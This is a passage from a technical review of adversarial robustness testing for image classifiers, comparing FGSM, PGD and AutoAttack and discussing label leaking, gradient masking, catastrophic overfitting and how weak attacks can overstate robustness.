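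Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, looked for this effect by comparing FGSM and PGD-7 perturbations. They took a network that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet and retrained its last layer on Caltech256, a collection of object photographs, with budgets of up to 32/255. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two perturbations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If both perturbations move every pixel by the full budget, a similarity of 0.8 means that they move 10% of the pixels in opposite directions.

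FGSM and PGD became less similar as the budget grew, and FGSM became weaker relative to PGD in both the loss it reached and the errors it caused. At 4/255 and 8/255, Zhao and Bagchi still judged the two attacks similar enough for FGSM to replace PGD in training.

The losses and errors are better evidence here than the cosine similarity, because two attacks can differ in direction and be equally strong. Mądry and colleagues found PGD perturbations at nearly right angles to one another that reached almost the same loss. Zhao and Bagchi also trained a separate network with FGSM at each budget, so the trend reflects both the larger budget and the different training.

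Two studies of a larger set of networks make it possible to separate budget from training. Both use NAS-Bench-201, a catalogue of small image-network designs built for neural architecture search, the automated search for good designs. It contains 6,466 designs that are really different from one another. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, trained every one of them against PGD-7 at 8/255, three times on each of three datasets, and then attacked them with FGSM and PGD-20. On CIFAR-10, the design with the best average robustness had these accuracies:

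| Budget | FGSM | PGD-20 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 69.8% | 69.2% | 0.6 points |
| 8/255 | 53.7% | 48.2% | 5.5 points |

The perturbation budget grew by a factor of 2.7, and the accuracy gap between the single-step attack and multi-step PGD grew by a factor of about nine. A curvature term, which scales with the square of the budget, would have grown by a factor of about seven. The two factors agree only roughly because a gap in accuracy isn't proportional to an error in the loss, but the change is in the direction the approximation predicts.

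Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, had earlier attacked the same 6,466 designs after ordinary training on clean images. Even at 1/255, an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget, FGSM was far from exact. The designs that did best under FGSM in one of their searches had an average accuracy of 69.1% under FGSM, 48.3% under 40-step PGD and 23.2% under 100 steps of APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. (The figure for APGD is the more telling one. Jung and colleagues describe their PGD as aiming for the class that the network considers least likely, which is a hard target.)

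FGSM nearly matched PGD-20 on adversarially trained networks at a budget of 3/255, but not on normally trained networks even at 1/255, so a tester can't infer from the budget alone that the loss is nearly linear.

Jung and colleagues also ranked the designs by a local measure, the size of the Jacobian, the table of rates at which each output changes with each pixel. This ranking agreed well with the one from FGSM, and with those from stronger attacks at small budgets. The agreement with the stronger attacks broke down at larger budgets, most of all for APGD. This fits the idea that FGSM measures a network's behaviour close to the original image.

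### When the order survives

Let $F_1$ and $F_2$ be the accuracies of two models under FGSM, $P_1$ and $P_2$ their accuracies under PGD, and $g_i = F_i - P_i$ the gap for each model. Then

$$P_1 > P_2 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad F_1 - F_2 > g_1 - g_2$$

A model that leads by two points under FGSM also leads under PGD, unless the gap between its FGSM and PGD accuracy is at least two points larger than its rival's. More generally, the two attacks rank a pair of models in the same order if the models' gaps differ by less than their FGSM accuracies do.

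The networks of Wu and colleagues illustrate this. The table shows designs that several search methods picked, along with the best design in the whole collection, all at 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

| Design picked by | FGSM | PGD-20 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 21.5% | 21.3% | 0.2 points |
| AdvRush | 35.2% | 33.0% | 2.2 points |
| NASI | 41.0% | 37.9% | 3.1 points |
| KNAS | 52.1% | 47.2% | 4.9 points |
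| (best in the collection) | 53.7% | 48.2% | 5.5 points |

The gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy grows with FGSM accuracy, perhaps because more correctly classified images remain that PGD can still make the network misclassify. But from the top row to the bottom, FGSM accuracy rises by 32.2 points and the gap by only 5.3, so both attacks rank the networks in the same order.

### Rank correlations over 6,466 designs

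Spearman's rank correlation ρ is the usual measure of how well two tests agree on the order of a set of models. It is 1 when the orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Without ties, the root-mean-square difference between the models' ranks in the two tests is about √((1 − ρ)/6) times the number of models, or 41% of that number when the orders are unrelated.

Wu and colleagues calculated the correlations on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, both for their own networks and for those of Jung and colleagues. The last column shows the formula applied to their results.

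| Training | Tests compared | ρ | Typical shift in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | FGSM and PGD | 0.998 | 2% |
| Adversarial | No attack and PGD | 0.985 | 5% |
| Normal | FGSM and PGD | 0.487 | 29% |
| Normal | No attack and PGD | 0.322 | 34% |
| Normal | No attack and FGSM | 0.891 | 13% |

The correlation of 0.998 is the best evidence that FGSM can rank models. However, ranking the same networks by clean accuracy, with no attack, already gives 0.985. The collection includes some very poor designs that do badly on every test, and with such a wide range of quality, any two sensible tests give similar rankings. For example, the best design with four of its six connections removed had a clean accuracy of only 53.2%, compared with 79.5% for the best design with none removed. The correlation also doesn't show that FGSM can pick out the best few designs, because even a 2% shift in a list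 of 6,466 is about 120 places.

Wu and colleagues came closer to testing that by running searches on the collection, each of which could look up 150 designs, and averaging the results over 100 runs. Their best search method found designs with 48.1% accuracy under PGD-20 whether FGSM or PGD guided it, and the best design in the collection has 48.2%. FGSM worked as well as PGD here, but the choice of guide made little difference, since even a search guided by clean accuracy reached 47.8%.

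Among the normally trained networks, the FGSM ranking was similar to the clean-accuracy ranking but only loosely related to the PGD ranking. The loose relation to PGD may be partly because PGD at 8/255 leaves such networks with so little accuracy that their order depends on a few images.

That can't be the whole explanation, because FGSM was also a poor guide at 1/255, where the networks still had plenty of accuracy to lose. Jung and colleagues ran the same kind of search there. The table compares designs from a search guided by clean accuracy with designs from a search guided by FGSM:

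| Attack at 1/255 | Clean-guided search | FGSM-guided search | Best in the collection | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 63.95% | 69.10% | 69.24% | 97% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 41.17% | 48.27% | 58.85% | 40% |
| APGD, 100 steps | 18.74% | 23.18% | 54.02% | 13% |

Jung and colleagues point out that searching with FGSM improved robustness to the stronger attacks. The search found almost the best possible designs against FGSM, but it missed most of the improvement available against APGD.

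FGSM's ranking of designs was also more repeatable. Designs that did well under FGSM on CIFAR-10 tended to do well under FGSM on the other two datasets, while for the multi-step attacks the correlation between datasets was close to zero or negative. A researcher who checked FGSM only by repeating it on new data would therefore have been reassured. FGSM results were probably consistent because they are closely related to clean accuracy, which also carries over between datasets.

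### A mixed score for 326 ImageNet models

All the networks in NAS-Bench-201 have the same overall structure, and each study trained its networks the same way. Models from different sources are less likely to have similar gaps. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) compared 326 publicly available ImageNet models on nine qualities, including adversarial robustness. Their robustness score was the geometric mean of a model's accuracies under FGSM and 10-step PGD at 8/255, each divided by the model's clean accuracy.

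This score can be much higher than the result under the stronger attack justifies. A model that kept 64% of its clean accuracy under FGSM and 16% under PGD would score 0.32, although the PGD result shows that it keeps at most 16% under the worst perturbations.

Hesse and colleagues did not use AutoAttack because it reduced nearly all models without adversarial training to an accuracy below 0.1, so it hardly distinguished between them. The mean score fell from 0.20 to 0.04. They also cite earlier criticism that AutoAttack changes images so much that the changes are easy to detect, and that its results depend on image resolution.

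If nearly all the models fail, nearly all of them lack robustness at the budget tested. A ranking needs scores that differ, but testing at a smaller budget could have spread them out without weakening the attack. Whether a detector would notice a perturbation is a separate matter, because a norm-bounded threat model permits every perturbation within the budget.

The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.64, which corresponds to a model typically shifting about 80 places in a ranking of 326. Hesse and colleagues call this correlation fairly high, and they report that almost none of their conclusions about training methods and architectures would change if they used AutoAttack.

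One comparison does look very different. It concerns a long training recipe called A1, which is separate from adversarial training:

| Models | FGSM and PGD score | AutoAttack score |
|---|---|---|
| 19 models with ordinary training | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| The same architectures with A1 training | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| 11 models with adversarial training | 0.52 | 0.68 |

A1 training appears to give nearly as much robustness as adversarial training when measured with the faster attack, but AutoAttack removes almost all of it. Ranking models by FGSM risks this kind of error when the models were trained differently.

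The adversarially trained models scored higher under AutoAttack than under FGSM and PGD. That would be very surprising at equal budgets, so AutoAttack probably had a smaller budget. The correlation of 0.64 therefore reflects a difference in budget as well as in attack. The A1 result also becomes more striking, because the models in it failed even though AutoAttack was apparently allowed to change the images less.

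### Where researchers use FGSM for screening

Architecture search is the most natural use for a single-step result, because there are thousands of candidates and a mistake about one of them matters little. FGSM may even be better than PGD for some search methods. Wu and colleagues scored untrained networks with a formula based on their gradients at attacked images, and the scores generally predicted the trained networks' accuracy better when the images came from FGSM than when they came from PGD.

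A faster test often saves little of the total computation, though. Wu and colleagues trained each network for 50 passes through 50,000 images, computing seven gradients for the attack and one for the weights per image in each pass, or about 20 million in all. Testing the network with PGD-20 on 10,000 images takes 200,000 gradients, 1% as many. FGSM saves a larger share when the networks are already trained, as they were for Jung and colleagues, but its ranking of those networks was unreliable.

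A search that relies on FGSM should compare candidates trained with the same method. The searcher should first run FGSM and multi-step PGD on a sample of the candidates and check that the two attacks rank them in the same order, especially near the top. The finalists still need testing with a stronger attack.

Monitoring a network during training is another strong case for a single-step attack, since the test may have to run after every pass through the data. This works only if the gap between FGSM and PGD stays roughly constant as the network changes. The gap changes when the network is trained with FGSM and catastrophic overfitting sets in. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) describes how clean accuracy then stays high while accuracy under strong attacks falls almost to zero. Zhao and Bagchi trained with FGSM in about a quarter of the time PGD-7 took,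 and robustness at 8/255 was 1.39 points lower on average. But they measured that robustness with PGD-10, and also with AutoAttack on two of the datasets.

Another option is to run PGD-20 on 500 images, which takes as many gradients as running FGSM on 10,000. At an accuracy of about 50%, a sample of 500 has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy under FGSM was 10.3 percentage points higher than under PGD. The small sample gives a noisier estimate, but it would reveal a collapse in accuracy that FGSM misses.

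FGSM suits student work because it takes only a few lines of code and has a known right answer for logistic regression, so a student can check an implementation exactly. It is enough to show that an undefended network is vulnerable, but a student who wants to show that a defence works needs a stronger attack.

*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) relies on FGSM for a similar reason. It gave three commercial AI models a written specification and asked them to audit medical prediction models. The agents had to program four tests and combine the results into a score out of 100. FGSM was the main gradient-based test and carried 35% of the weight. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 succeeded in all 18 of their runs, and GPT-4o in 11 of 18. FGSM is a sensible choice for measuring whether an agent can follow a specification, because it is short and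 the result is easy to check.

The same score is also used to judge the medical model's robustness, and FGSM provides much weaker evidence for that purpose. The data are tables of patient measurements instead of images, and some of the models consist of decision trees, which have no useful gradients. The agents therefore compute gradients on a logistic regression that stands in for the real model. On breast cancer data, they attacked a model that was itself a logistic regression. It ranked nearly all malignant and benign cases correctly before the attack and almost perfectly in reverse afterward, which is valid evidence that the model is vulnerable.

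The tree-based models hardened with FGSM examples got a perfect FGSM score of 1.0 on both datasets. Eniolade acknowledges that the test can't show whether the models are really resistant or the stand-in failed to find a harmful direction. The hardened breast cancer model scored 90.41 overall, and the scheme rates models at 80 or above as ready for production. The model would lose that rating if a better attack reduced its FGSM component from 1.0 to below about 0.70. At 0, its total would be 55.41, which the scheme classes as not recommended for use.

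## Models that withstand FGSM but not PGD

FGSM gives its most misleading results on networks trained with FGSM. Such a network may classify almost all FGSM images correctly and almost no PGD images. Researchers use three terms for what goes wrong. Label leaking means that the attacked image reveals its true label because the attack used that label to compute the gradient. Gradient masking means that the model's gradients fail to guide an attack to adversarial examples that exist. Catastrophic overfitting is the sudden collapse in accuracy under PGD that FGSM training can cause. It leaves the network with masked gradients, but masking can also come from the design of a defence.

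### Label leaking

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet, replacing half of the images in each batch with FGSM versions. The network correctly labelled 76.6% of clean images and 88.7% of images in which FGSM had changed pixel values by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A well-designed attack can't raise accuracy, because the attacker could always leave the image unchanged.

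An attack can help a classifier, as in the following example. Suppose a network predicts class 1 when its score is positive and class 2 when it is negative. Suppose also that changing one background pixel by a fraction *u* of the attack budget adds 2*u* − 7*u*³ to the score, ignoring the attack's effect on other pixels. The slope at *u* = 0 is 2, so the score seems to rise with *u*.

If the true label is class 1, the attacker wants a lower score, and FGSM sets *u* to −1, which adds 5 to the score. If the true label is class 2, FGSM sets *u* to 1, which subtracts 5. Either way, the attack pushes the score towards the correct class. When the other pixels of a class 1 image give a score of −2, the network misclassifies the clean image but classifies the attacked image correctly.

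If the attacker uses the predicted label instead of the true one, FGSM sets *u* to 1, because the network predicts class 2 for that image. The score drops to −7 and the prediction stays wrong. This matches Kurakin and colleagues' definition, in which a label has leaked if the network is right when the attack uses the true label and wrong when it doesn't. Removing the true label stops the leak, but the network remains vulnerable, because setting *u* to 1 on a class 1 image would subtract 5 from its score. FGSM misses this change because it moves *u* the other way.

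Kurakin and colleagues think that FGSM leaks labels because it changes images in a simple way that a network can learn to recognise. The effect vanished when they used multi-step attacks or attacks that ignore the true label. They also re-examined the FGSM-trained MNIST classifier from 2014 and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at a budget of 0.3. Nobody had noticed because FGSM caused far more errors than that. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports accuracy above the clean level even when the attack does not use true labels, and suggests that a small step along the gradient can lower the loss of a network trained this way. If that is right, an attack that avoids the true label may still be a poor test.

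Training an ImageNet network with a one-step attack that does not use the true label did not make it robust. Kurakin and colleagues trained another network this way, using an attack that targets the class with the lowest predicted probability. At a budget of 8, its accuracy was 74.5% under that attack but 3.0% under the multi-step version, compared with 1.8% for a network with ordinary training.

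### Gradient masking in FGSM-trained networks

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explain this failure by looking at what single-step training minimizes. With FGSM as the attack, the training problem becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(\theta,\; x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)),\; y\big)\Big]$$

The weights θ appear twice, once in the loss and once in the choice of the attacked image. Training can therefore succeed by making the loss low throughout the budget, or by bending the loss so that FGSM chooses a harmless image. Tramèr and colleagues call the latter a degenerate minimum. Training can arrive there as follows:

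1. FGSM computes the gradient at the original image and moves every pixel by the full budget, to one corner of the allowed set.
2. The weight update lowers the loss at that corner.
3. The objective contains no term for the points in between or for the other corners, so the loss can stay high there.
4. The next time this image comes up, its gradient may still point towards a corner where the loss is now low.

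Suppose the loss along the line from an image to its FGSM version is 0.1 + 12*t*(1 − *t*), where *t* is the fraction of the budget used. Extrapolating from the slope at the start gives a loss of 12.1 at the full budget, but the true loss there is 0.1, so FGSM fails. At half the budget the loss is 3.1, which is high enough to force a wrong label with ten classes, so FGSM would succeed with that smaller budget.

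Tramèr and colleagues tested five MNIST network designs at a budget of 0.3. They used predicted labels to generate the FGSM training images, so label leaking cannot explain the results. They compared the loss under FGSM with the loss under a strong multi-step attack, for both ordinary and FGSM-trained networks. They also tried FGSM after a small random step, with the same total budget, and FGSM images transferred from a different, undefended network.

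| Network design | FGSM's share of the strong attack's loss, ordinary → FGSM-trained | Errors under FGSM | Random step, then FGSM | Best transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, convolutional | 17% → 0% | 2.2% | 14.8% | 10.7% |
| B, convolutional with input dropout | 25% → 8% | 11.6% | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| B without input dropout | 23% → 1% | 4.3% | 40.6% | 17.9% |
| C, convolutional | 25% → 0% | 3.7% | 17.1% | 29.3% |
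| D, fully connected | 49% → 16% | 25.5% | 47.5% | 32.1% |

After FGSM training, design C had 96.3% accuracy under FGSM, but an attacker with no access to its weights could cause about eight times as many errors with images made on another network. Input dropout, which randomly removes part of each image during training, largely prevented this problem in design B. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the improvement to the greater variety of attacked images.

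They found the same pattern in the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained with the one-step attack that targets the least likely class. That attack reached 19% of the strongest known loss on an ordinary Inception v3 but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network's gradients were larger on average, 0.17 compared with 0.10, so the attack failed because they pointed in the wrong direction, not because they had vanished. Vanishing gradients are a separate problem, which can defeat PGD as well. At a budget of 16/256, the one-step attack caused 26.6% errors. Adding a random step first raised this to 64.8%, more than the 58.3% from two gradient steps, so a random first step worked better than a gradient step.

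As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues generated some of the adversarial training images on other, fixed networks, whose gradients the training could not change. With three such networks, the worst-case error rate under transferred attacks fell from 40.8% to 33.4%, but the error rate under the one-step attack on the trained network itself rose from 26.6% to 43.3%. A tester who ran only that one-step attack would have misjudged which network was more robust to transferred images. Neither network withstood multi-step attacks with full access to its weights.

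Adding a random step to the FGSM attack used in training does not guarantee robustness to PGD. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on images from their random-step version of FGSM. Its accuracy was over 90% on such images but 18.0% under PGD-20.

### Masking by design, and its warning signs

Some defences mask gradients without training on FGSM images. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, and circumvented seven. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes the three mechanisms they identified. A defence can shatter gradients with an operation that has no useful derivative. It can randomize the network or its input, so that the gradient changes from one computation to the next. It can also feed a network's output back into it many times,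 which makes gradients explode or vanish.

A model with masked gradients is not necessarily vulnerable. Rounding every MNIST pixel to 0 or 1 makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, but it also removes most of the perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues report that only 6% of the pixels in an average MNIST image lie between 0.2 and 0.8. A perturbation of at most 0.3 can push only those pixels across the rounding threshold of 0.5.

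Athalye and colleagues list five signs that gradients may be masked:

1. A one-step attack causes more errors than a multi-step attack. Many small steps can reach any image that one large step can, so the multi-step attack must have stalled. The model may be the cause, but steps too short to cover the budget would have the same effect. Masking can also be severe when this sign is missing, since multi-step attacks easily beat FGSM on most FGSM-trained networks.
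2. An attack without access to the weights causes more errors than one with access. The white-box attacker could have run the weaker attack too, so the gradients must have been a hindrance. Design C above is an example. The reverse result is weak reassurance, because transferred attacks often fail for reasons of their own.
3. Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. This is proof that the attack is inadequate on those images. Finding none is almost worthless as evidence, since random sampling easily misses rare errors.
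4. An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images. An attacker without a limit can always succeed, so an attack that fails has a bug or is following useless gradients. Total success without a limit says little about a budget of 8/255.
5. A larger budget does not bring more errors. Robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, yet the label-leaking ImageNet network went from 86.2% under FGSM at a budget of 2 to 88.7% at 8. For FGSM this sign is ambiguous, because FGSM can overshoot even on an ordinary network. For a well-tuned PGD attack it is much more suspicious.

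The presence of these signs is more reliable evidence than their absence, because each comes from comparing two imperfect attacks that may both miss the same adversarial examples.

### Catastrophic overfitting

By 2020, most researchers considered FGSM too weak for adversarial training. In *Fast Is Better Than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found that it could work with a small change, which was to start from a random point within the budget before taking one signed gradient step and projecting the result back. The table shows CIFAR-10 networks trained at a budget of 8/255 and tested with 50-step PGD, using ten runs per image.

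| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped early | 70.93% | 40.38% |
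| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Some of the highest clean accuracies came from networks with no robustness to PGD. During training, their accuracy under PGD rose at first, then fell to zero within a couple of epochs as they began to fit the FGSM images closely. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting.

One proposed explanation for why these models fail against PGD is that their FGSM training examples lack variety. When it starts from the original image, FGSM raises or lowers each pixel by exactly ε, or leaves it unchanged where the gradient is zero, so the network never trains on intermediate changes. After robustness to PGD collapsed, PGD perturbations tended to lie between the original image and the edge of the perturbation budget, where training had supplied no examples.

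The result for the step of 16/255 supports this explanation. The random start shifts each pixel by between −8 and 8 levels, so a step of 16 always carries it to the edge of its range or beyond. Projection then puts every pixel exactly at the edge, so the training images have no intermediate changes, and the network collapses. With a step of 10, about three pixels in eight end up short of the edge. Training computed the gradient at a random point in both cases, so that alone was not enough to prevent the collapse.

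Tramèr and colleagues' method has the same weakness. It shifts each pixel by half the budget in a random direction and then by half the budget along the gradient, so every pixel changes by −ε, 0 or ε. Wong and colleagues repeated it on MNIST with ten random seeds and got an average accuracy of 34.6% under PGD, with a standard deviation of 36.1 points. Their own version averaged 86.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

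Detecting the collapse took little computation. At the end of each pass through the data, Wong and colleagues ran a 5-step PGD attack on one batch of training images and stopped if accuracy suddenly dropped. The check doesn't need held-out images because accuracy under PGD falls to zero on the training data too, unlike in ordinary overfitting, where a network does well on its training data and badly on new data. A batch of 128 images is large enough to distinguish 40% accuracy from 0%. Five steps on 128 images take 640 gradients, compared with about 100,000 for one pass of FGSM training over CIFAR-10.

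Wong and colleagues' main result was a CIFAR-10 network trained with FGSM that reached 45% accuracy under PGD after 6.34 minutes of training on one graphics card. The original PGD training code of Mądry and colleagues would have taken about 83 hours on the same hardware. Most of the speedup came from a different network, a faster learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic. With these changes, 7-step PGD training reached 45% in 17.49 minutes, about 280 times as fast as the original code. Replacing PGD with FGSM made training a further 2.8 times as fast. With more training time, PGD produced the more robust network (see the last row of the table).

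### Gradient alignment

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed a way to measure whether one gradient is enough, in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020). Gradient alignment is the average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget:

$$\mathrm{GA} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x,y),\; \nabla_x L(x+\eta,y)\big)\Big], \qquad \eta \sim U[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^d$$

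If the loss is linear, the gradient is the same everywhere and the alignment is 1. If the alignment is near 0, the gradient at the image contains almost no information about the rest of the allowed set. We should therefore expect alignment to be low in a collapsed network, and expect that keeping it high during training will prevent the collapse. The GradAlign training method adds a penalty proportional to 1 minus the alignment.

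Later comparisons support the prediction about training. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, Fares Mehouachi and Saif Jabari compared CIFAR-10 networks trained with several methods. At a perturbation budget of 10/255, networks trained with randomly started FGSM had 0% accuracy under 50-step PGD, while those trained with GradAlign had 41.4%. GradAlign's penalty adds a lot of computation because training has to differentiate a gradient.

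Alignment measures how far to trust FGSM's result, not how robust the model is. For example, FGSM easily fooled a logistic regression trained on MNIST 3s and 7s, even though the gradient of such a model always points along the same line and its alignment is therefore exactly 1.

Cosine similarity can also miss gradient changes that affect FGSM, which uses only the sign of each entry. Suppose the gradient is (0.8, −0.1, 0.02) at an image and (0.8, 0.1, −0.02) at a nearby point. The cosine similarity is 0.97 because the first entry dominates, but two of the three signs have flipped.

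### The ℓp-FGSM study

Mehouachi and Jabari think that this kind of concentrated gradient causes catastrophic overfitting. They measure concentration with a participation ratio, adapted from quantum mechanics:

$$\mathrm{PR}_1 = \left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2, \qquad \cos\theta = \sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_1/d}$$

Here *g* is the gradient, *d* is the number of pixel values and θ is the angle between the gradient and FGSM's pattern of signs. PR₁ is *d* when all entries of the gradient have the same magnitude and 1 when only one entry is non-zero. For the gradient (0.8, −0.1, 0.02), PR₁ is 1.3 out of a maximum of 3, and cos θ is 0.66. In their experiments, the ratio dropped sharply when the collapse began.

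Their method, ℓp-FGSM, still takes one step but moves pixels with small gradients a little less:

$$\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1}, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1$$

The step is proportional to the gradient when *p* = 2 and approaches FGSM as *p* grows. For the example gradient and *p* = 32, the three pixels move by 1.00, 0.93 and 0.88 times ε. No fixed *p* worked well everywhere. Values of 2 and 4 were stable but gave only 20–40% accuracy under PGD, while values of 32 and above eventually led to collapse. The method therefore chooses *p* for each image, using lower values when the gradient is concentrated.

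On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Mehouachi and Jabari report an average accuracy of 51.31% under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. Both figures are averages over several networks, so the 8.9-point difference does not describe any single model. The two averages also seem to come from different training runs, since clean accuracy was 81.67% in one set of results and 79.81% in the other. For networks trained with randomly started FGSM, the same two sets show 0% accuracy under PGD and 35.77% under AutoAttack, which could hardly happen if the networks were the same.

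In a later experiment, they ran every test on every network, which allows a fairer comparison. They combined ℓp-FGSM with a random start and a penalty for changes in the logits, and measured 56.12% accuracy under PGD-50 and 49.62% under AutoAttack. One of three training runs collapsed when they used an ordinary FGSM step in the same recipe, while none collapsed with the ℓp step. This fits their explanation, although three runs are too few to show a reliable difference.

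### Single-step training compared with PGD training

Pan and Yao (2026) set out the protocol for that experiment in *FastAT Benchmark*. They trained the same network design with over 20 methods, using three random seeds for each. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, with standard deviations.

| Training method | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42.5 ± 0.3% | 37.3 ± 0.3% | 33 min |
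| FGSM, random start | 48.3 ± 5.3% | 43.1 ± 5.3% | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 52.9 ± 0.3% | 48.0 ± 0.6% | 94 min |
| ELLE (encourages a locally linear loss) | 47.2 ± 8.8% | 32.5 ± 25.3% | 49 min |
| SSAT (designed to avoid collapse) | 51.5 ± 0.6% | 38.3 ± 1.6% | 35 min |
| LIET (removes label information) | 56.0 ± 0.2% | 50.0 ± 0.2% | 43 min |
| NuAT (penalizes inconsistent outputs) | 54.6 ± 0.3% | 50.1 ± 0.2% | 49 min |
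| PGD | 46.3 ± 0.1% | 44.3 ± 0.1% | 116 min |
| PGD with weight averaging | 54.2 ± 0.2% | 50.5 ± 0.2% | 117 min |

Plain FGSM training did not end at 0% here, probably because Pan and Yao kept the version of each network with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on validation images. Much like early stopping, this selects a version from before the network collapsed. Under AutoAttack, LIET and NuAT came within half a percentage point of the accuracy of the best PGD training, and they took less than half the time to train.

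Results like these are the basis for a reasonable objection: single-step training can be stable, so the gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy is the fault of poor recipes. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) had already reported single-step networks that withstood both single-step and multi-step attacks. The best evidence comes from MNIST, where Wong and colleagues computed exact robust accuracy for small networks at a budget of 0.1. It was 96.8% after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training. No attack can overturn those figures. (At the usual budget of 0.3 the calculation took too long.)

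The objection is correct about training, but a method that is stable in one setting may fail in another. Wong and colleagues trained with randomly started FGSM and got 46% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, while Mehouachi and Jabari got 0% at the same budget with a larger network and a different schedule. NuAT was among the best methods on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it averaged 14.4% under AutoAttack, compared with 26.9% for PGD training with weight averaging.

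The objection doesn't make FGSM a better test, because stable and collapsed networks can both have high accuracy under it. Researchers could tell them apart only because they also ran PGD, AutoAttack or an exact calculation. Wong and colleagues conclude that defenders don't need a strong attack during training, but they still test their own models with many steps and restarts.

### How selection widens the gap

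Even without FGSM training, choosing models by their results under a weak attack favours those that look more robust than they are. Uesato and colleagues argue that an attack defines a substitute for the real objective, and that models may improve on the substitute rather than on the real objective. They call this obscurity to an adversary.

The argument can be put in numbers. Let *S* be a defence's accuracy under a weak attack, *R* its robust accuracy and *g* the gap between them, so that *S* = *R* + *g*. Suppose that *R* and *g* vary independently among the candidates, with roughly normal distributions and standard deviations σ_R and σ_g. When a candidate's score is above average, the expected share of its lead that comes from the gap is

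$$\frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_R^2+\sigma_g^2}$$

If the standard deviations are 3 points for robust accuracy and 6 points for the gap, the share is 80%. A defence that scores 10 points above average is then about 2 points more robust than average, and the attack overestimates its robust accuracy by 8 points more than usual. With more candidates, the winner's lead and the overestimate both tend to be larger.

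Selecting models by their performance against FGSM does little harm when the gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy barely varies among them. For example, the adversarially trained designs in NAS-Bench-201 ranked almost identically under the two attacks. Selection does the most harm when the candidates include different kinds of defence, or when it happens through training. FGSM training makes thousands of weight updates, each favouring whatever lowers the loss on FGSM images.

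A model can also do well against PGD but poorly against a stronger attack. Pan and Yao chose each network's final version by its PGD-10 accuracy. SSAT's accuracy was 5.2 points higher than that of PGD training without weight averaging under PGD-50, but 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack. ELLE's accuracy under AutoAttack has a standard deviation of 25.3 points, which is what three runs would give if two reached about 47% and the third about 3%. By the same reasoning, the third run would have had about 37% under PGD-50. Choosing by PGD-10 did not screen out these gaps, though it may not have caused them, since the rejected versions could have had them too. A tester can guard against this by keeping one strong attack out of every training and selection decision and running it only on the final model.

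## How PGD itself overestimates robustness

PGD finds many errors that FGSM misses, but accuracy under PGD is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and for some networks it is far too high. Croce and Hein reduced one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack from the published 66.9% to 26.9%. They found that PGD can fail because it uses a fixed step size and because it usually maximizes the cross-entropy loss.

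### Why more steps may not help

Under an ℓ∞ budget, PGD moves every pixel by the same amount at every step. If the best value for a pixel lies inside its permitted range, the pixel ends up oscillating around that value. Smaller steps reduce the oscillation, but the attack then needs many more steps to cross the allowed set.

Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps with seven step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε, on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The loss levelled off after a few steps except when the steps were extremely small, and those runs did no better in the end. PGD-1000 may therefore be hardly stronger than PGD-50. The usual check for convergence is to double the number of steps and see whether the attack finds more errors. This detects runs that were too short, but an attack that is stuck because of its step size will still pass.

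Their replacement, APGD (Auto-PGD), adjusts the step size itself, so the tester chooses only the number of steps:

1. Start with a step size of 2ε, enough to move a pixel from one end of its range to the other.
2. At each of several checkpoints, count how many steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss. If fewer than 75% did, halve the step size.
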